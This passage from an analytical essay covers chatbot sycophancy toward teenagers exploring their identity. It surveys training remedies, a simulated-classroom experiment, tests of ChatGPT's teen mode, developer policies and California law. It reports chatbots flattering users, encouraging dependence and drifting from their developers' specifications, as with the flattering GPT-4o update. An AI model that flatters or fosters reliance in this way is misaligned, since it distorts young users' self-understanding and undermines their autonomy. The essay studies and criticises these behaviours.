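Small errors in the penalty make a large difference, so a developer would have to keep measuring the result and adjusting it.

A different method is to train the model on examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei et al., 2023) reports that models trained this way became less likely to repeat the user's opinion.

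Both methods require someone to decide which agreement is sycophantic. That is easy when a user gets a sum wrong, but there is no known right answer to check "I'm just not a people person" against. A developer who penalised all agreement with self-descriptions would train the chatbot to question people who know themselves well. A narrower rule would penalise replies that go beyond what the user has said, such as recommending a solitary career based on one sentence. Raters could apply that rule without knowing what the teenager is really like.

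The developer would also need separate penalties for praise and agreement, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two are largely separate inside models.

### What the chatbot assumes about the user

A chatbot may agree with someone because it has inferred that they want reassurance. Researchers can sometimes find such inferences in a model's internal activity and alter them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) found a model's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social class, and showed that changing an estimate changed the model's answers. A developer could look for the model's estimate of how much reassurance a user wants and lower it in conversations about identity.

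The drawback is that some users want and need reassurance. A chatbot that assumed users wanted a detached assessment would poorly serve a teenager who has just come out to hostile parents. Users also can't see this kind of change, so they couldn't correct a wrong assumption.

Changing what a chatbot remembers is simpler and easier for users to check. Instead of "User is not a people person", it could store "In March, the user wondered whether they were a people person", which keeps the doubt and the date. A developer could also make such notes expire, or have the chatbot ask the user whether they still apply.

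### A simulated classroom

Before releasing a model, developers can test it on simulated young users over many turns. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Rin Tamai and Yuya Dan of Matsuyama University also simulated how a chatbot affects its users. Their September 2026 experiments used classrooms of 20 simulated students who chatted, quarrelled and confided in one another according to fixed rules.

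Students under high stress might consult a chatbot, and more dependent students did so more often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the chatbot's reply in one of six styles. A second call to the same model used the exchange to update the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each style ran for 50 simulated days in ten classrooms. The table shows the average difference from the same classrooms without a chatbot.

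| Chatbot's style | Self-reliance | AI dependence | Stress | Extra students who stopped attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms everything and praises the student | −0.48 | +0.51 | −0.12 | 3.8 |
| Echoes the student without affirming or denying | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.21 | 10.5 |
| Calmly proposes solutions | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.4 |
| Tells the student to face reality instead of asking an AI | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.15 | 4.5 |
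| Blames the people around the student | −0.53 | +0.54 | +0.23 | 12.7 |
| Blames the student | −0.32 | −0.09 | +0.30 | 10.1 |

The affirming chatbot lowered self-reliance and raised dependence in all ten classrooms, but the rules made this result likely. A student's self-reliance rose whenever they handled a worry without the chatbot, and it rose more when they kept the worry to themselves than when they confided in a friend they hadn't quarrelled with.

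Once a student's dependence reached 0.40, they also began sending the chatbot a fixed message saying that nobody in class understood them and that they felt calmest chatting with the AI. The second model received this message with the label "dependence" and usually raised the student's dependence again. In one classroom with the affirming chatbot, 34 of 51 consultations used that message, and nine students ended with the highest possible dependence and no self-reliance.

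The drop in stress disappeared when Tamai and Dan cut the second model's adjustments to 30% of their original size in one simulated classroom. The affirming chatbot still raised dependence, but it left students more stressed than they were with no chatbot. Tamai and Dan say their results don't measure effects on people. The simulation has no variable for identity, exploration or self-certainty.

Simulated students are more useful for finding out how a chatbot behaves, because the chatbot's replies are real even though the student is invented. A developer could script a 15-year-old who says they aren't a people person and, ten messages later, describes talking happily with a friend until midnight. The test would show whether the chatbot brings up the friend or keeps recommending solitary hobbies. The developer could repeat the conversation thousands of times, changing only the user's age or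 how sure they sound.

Such tests need a varied set of simulated users, because a model can learn to treat a small minority of users differently, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did. Even then, the tests can't show how a real teenager would respond, because how much more certain a simulated teenager becomes depends on assumptions made by a programmer or built into a language model.

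Human testers can add some realism. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families about technology. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked for 15 minutes about harming herself on an account linked to a parent, and ChatGPT didn't alert the parent. Other conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder lasted up to an hour, also without an alert. The same method would work for conversations about identity, though adults posing as teenagers may not write or react as teenagers do.

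### Three replies to one remark

Suppose a teenager types, "I think I'm just not a people person." A chatbot could reply with praise, such as "It's really perceptive of you to notice that," or with agreement, such as "Yes, that sounds like you." Or it could accept the remark and ask an open question, such as "Thanks for telling me. When does being around people feel hard, and when does it feel easier?" The table shows what each body of evidence predicts.

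| Evidence | Praise | Agreement | Acceptance with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verification in adults | Pleasant at first, but someone who thinks badly of themselves may come to doubt it | Attractive on reflection to someone who is sure of the self-view | No clear prediction, because the reply gives no verdict |
| Self-verification in young people | Welcome, especially after a recent success | Some interest in hearing about a specific weakness, but less in spending time with the critic | No clear prediction |
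| Markant's model | No change, because a compliment about self-awareness says nothing about sociability | A teenager who was 60% sure becomes 82% sure | No change until the teenager recalls new evidence |
| Families and listeners | Little evidence | Less exploration, judging by families in which mothers often agreed | The teenager keeps the idea in mind and may examine it |
| Chatbot experiments | More enjoyment, and perhaps a briefly higher opinion of oneself | More certainty than after criticism, but perhaps no more than after a neutral reply | About as much certainty as after agreement |
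| Preference training | Quick approval from many users | Approval from users who want confirmation | Probably fewer hearts than a cheerful reply |

The evidence conflicts most on how a chatbot's agreement affects a user's certainty. Markant's model predicts a large increase, but the experiments comparing sycophantic and neutral chatbots found little difference. The model describes someone who has little other evidence and thinks the chatbot may be an excellent judge, while the experiments involved adults discussing their own lives. A teenager could resemble either, depending on how much they already know about themselves and how much they trust the chatbot.

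Asking an open question looks like the safest response for exploration, but nobody has tested it directly, and some teenagers may take it as quiet approval. Asking the question probably matters as much as accepting what the teenager says. In the simulated classroom, the chatbot that only echoed students left them more stressed than the one that affirmed everything. This result is a language model's prediction, but a real teenager might also find an echo useless.

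Ashokkumar and Swann also suggest acknowledging a negative self-view while pointing to strengths. Their example is "I agree that you may have some negative qualities that don't matter to me". A chatbot could tell this teenager, "Big groups do seem to wear you out. You also talked to your friend until midnight." The acknowledgement shows that the chatbot has understood, which should make the strength easier to believe. The second sentence also gives the teenager evidence against the self-view, which plain agreement would not.

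The way a strength is described affects how people respond to it. In one study that Ashokkumar and Swann describe, people with low self-esteem wrote about why they had succeeded at something, such as a speech. They then rated their ability higher and kept trying after a later failure. In another, people wrote about why their partner admired them, and still felt better about themselves and the relationship two weeks later. But asking people to consider the broad meaning of a compliment can backfire by reminding them how badly it fits their self-view. A compliment about one specific act avoids this, though it may also leave the self-view unchanged. Ashokkumar and Swann say that researchers have so far shown only short-term effects.

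This reply is risky for someone whose self-view is still tentative. "Big groups do seem to wear you out" is a form of agreement, and a teenager who was only wondering might take it as settled. The reply is better suited to people already convinced of something bad about themselves than to people still working out what they are like.

### What developers do about minors

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, describing how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, the company calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity" and asks the assistant to support users' explorations without constraining their conclusions (OpenAI, 2025).

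Two of OpenAI's examples resemble the teenager's remark. When a user asks whether to break up with someone, the recommended reply leaves the decision to them and asks when their feelings began to change. OpenAI marks "Honestly? Yes" as a violation. When a user feels like giving up on people, the recommended reply says a short break can be fine and suggests telling friends how they feel. The rejected reply agrees that people let you down and invites the user to rely on the chatbot.

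Those examples apply to users of any age, but OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced additional principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI commits to putting teenagers' safety first, encouraging offline relationships, being transparent, and treating teenagers "like teens, neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". Its list of higher-risk topics includes self-harm, romantic role-play, body image and requests to keep dangerous secrets, but doesn't mention validation or trying out identities.

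OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described "emotional overreliance" on the technology as very common among young people (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens. According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot may not use romantic language or terms of endearment with teenagers, and has stronger instructions not to suggest that it has feelings. Under the updated principles, it also should not encourage emotional dependence. But Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that teenagers can still turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, which may work against that aim.

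ChatGPT's teen mode switches on automatically when users give an age of 13 to 17 or when the system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's support page, says the estimate is based on signals such as conversation topics, when and how often someone uses ChatGPT, and the account's age. The system can override a stated birth date, and adults misjudged as minors can prove their age with a live selfie or an identity document.

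Even accurate age prediction sorts users by age, not by whether they are still exploring. It gives the adult version to a 22-year-old who is unsure about everything and the protected version to a 17-year-old with a settled identity.

Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to avoid sycophancy and not to foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. That standard is hard to apply to someone whose values are still forming, because what they would endorse may depend on which identity they settle into. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18, but minors may still use Claude through other companies' apps, and the constitution contains only brief guidance about them.

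Character.AI took the most drastic step in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters and offered them other features, such as interactive stories. This prevents the characters from endorsing a teenager's tentative identity in those chats, but it also takes away a place to try out pronouns or rehearse a difficult conversation.

Writing a specification for a model doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites the flattering GPT-4o update as an example of a model failing to do so. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. It has promised to publish evaluations for under-18s with its new models. These would be more informative about identity if they reported how often a model endorses a user's tentative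 self-description over a long conversation.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems able to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue. A New York law in force since November 2025 also requires regular reminders for users of all ages.

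None of these duties directly addresses affirmation. A reminder after three hours may reduce dependence, but a chatbot can endorse an identity in the first minute. Telling users that the chatbot is an AI may not help much either, since Cheng and colleagues found that replies influenced people just as much when labelled as AI as when labelled as human.

In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritize validating their beliefs or desires over accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that such broad restrictions might amount to banning minors from using these products. The rule would have been difficult to enforce for factual claims, and harder for a claim like "I'm not a people person", because a court would have had to decide what accuracy meant.

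### Harm, paternalism and users who leave

A chatbot that questions a teenager's identity could hurt them. A teenager who writes "I think I'm gay" and receives a list of other possibilities may conclude that even the chatbot disapproves, and stop looking for support. Defenders of these changes can answer that a chatbot doesn't have to challenge anyone. It can accept what a teenager says, offer information and let them decide how far to take the conversation. If the teenager is in danger or distress, support should come before exploration.

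That answer doesn't fully resolve the objection, because even a gentle question can imply a judgement. If a chatbot asks "What makes you think so?" when a teenager says they are gay but not when another says they are straight, it treats one identity as doubtful. The developer's values would then determine which identities need examining. Developers can test for this by sending pairs of messages that differ only in the identity mentioned. OpenAI already asks its models to apply the same standards in similar situations, but its example is about grading identical homework from students with different names.

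Paternalism is a harder problem. A teenager who asks for encouragement hasn't asked a company to manage their development, and some people do well after committing to an identity without much exploration. OpenAI distinguishes its own goal of benefiting humanity from the goals it wants its models to have, and it lets users easily override many of the Model Spec's instructions to avoid being paternalistic. It can still instruct a model to apply the under-18 principles in a particular conversation.

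Supporters of intervention can reply that no neutral option exists, since a chatbot trained on quick approval also steers people, though no one chose the direction. This is a good reason to stop rewarding affirmation by accident, but it doesn't justify training a chatbot to prolong exploration, which would replace one unrequested influence with another. A modest aim would be for the chatbot to leave the question as open as the teenager left it, and to give a direct opinion, with reasons, when asked.

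Users may also leave a less affirming chatbot. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half preferred the sycophantic chatbot, and teenagers who find one app tiresome can switch to another with fewer safeguards. In an extreme case, from one run of the simulated classroom, each of the 11 students whom the chatbot blamed consulted it once and never returned, and their added stress remained. But that chatbot was hostile, and one that asks questions with interest needn't drive anyone away. If a less affirming chatbot does lose some users, a rule covering every company would at least stop competitors from gaining them by flattering more.
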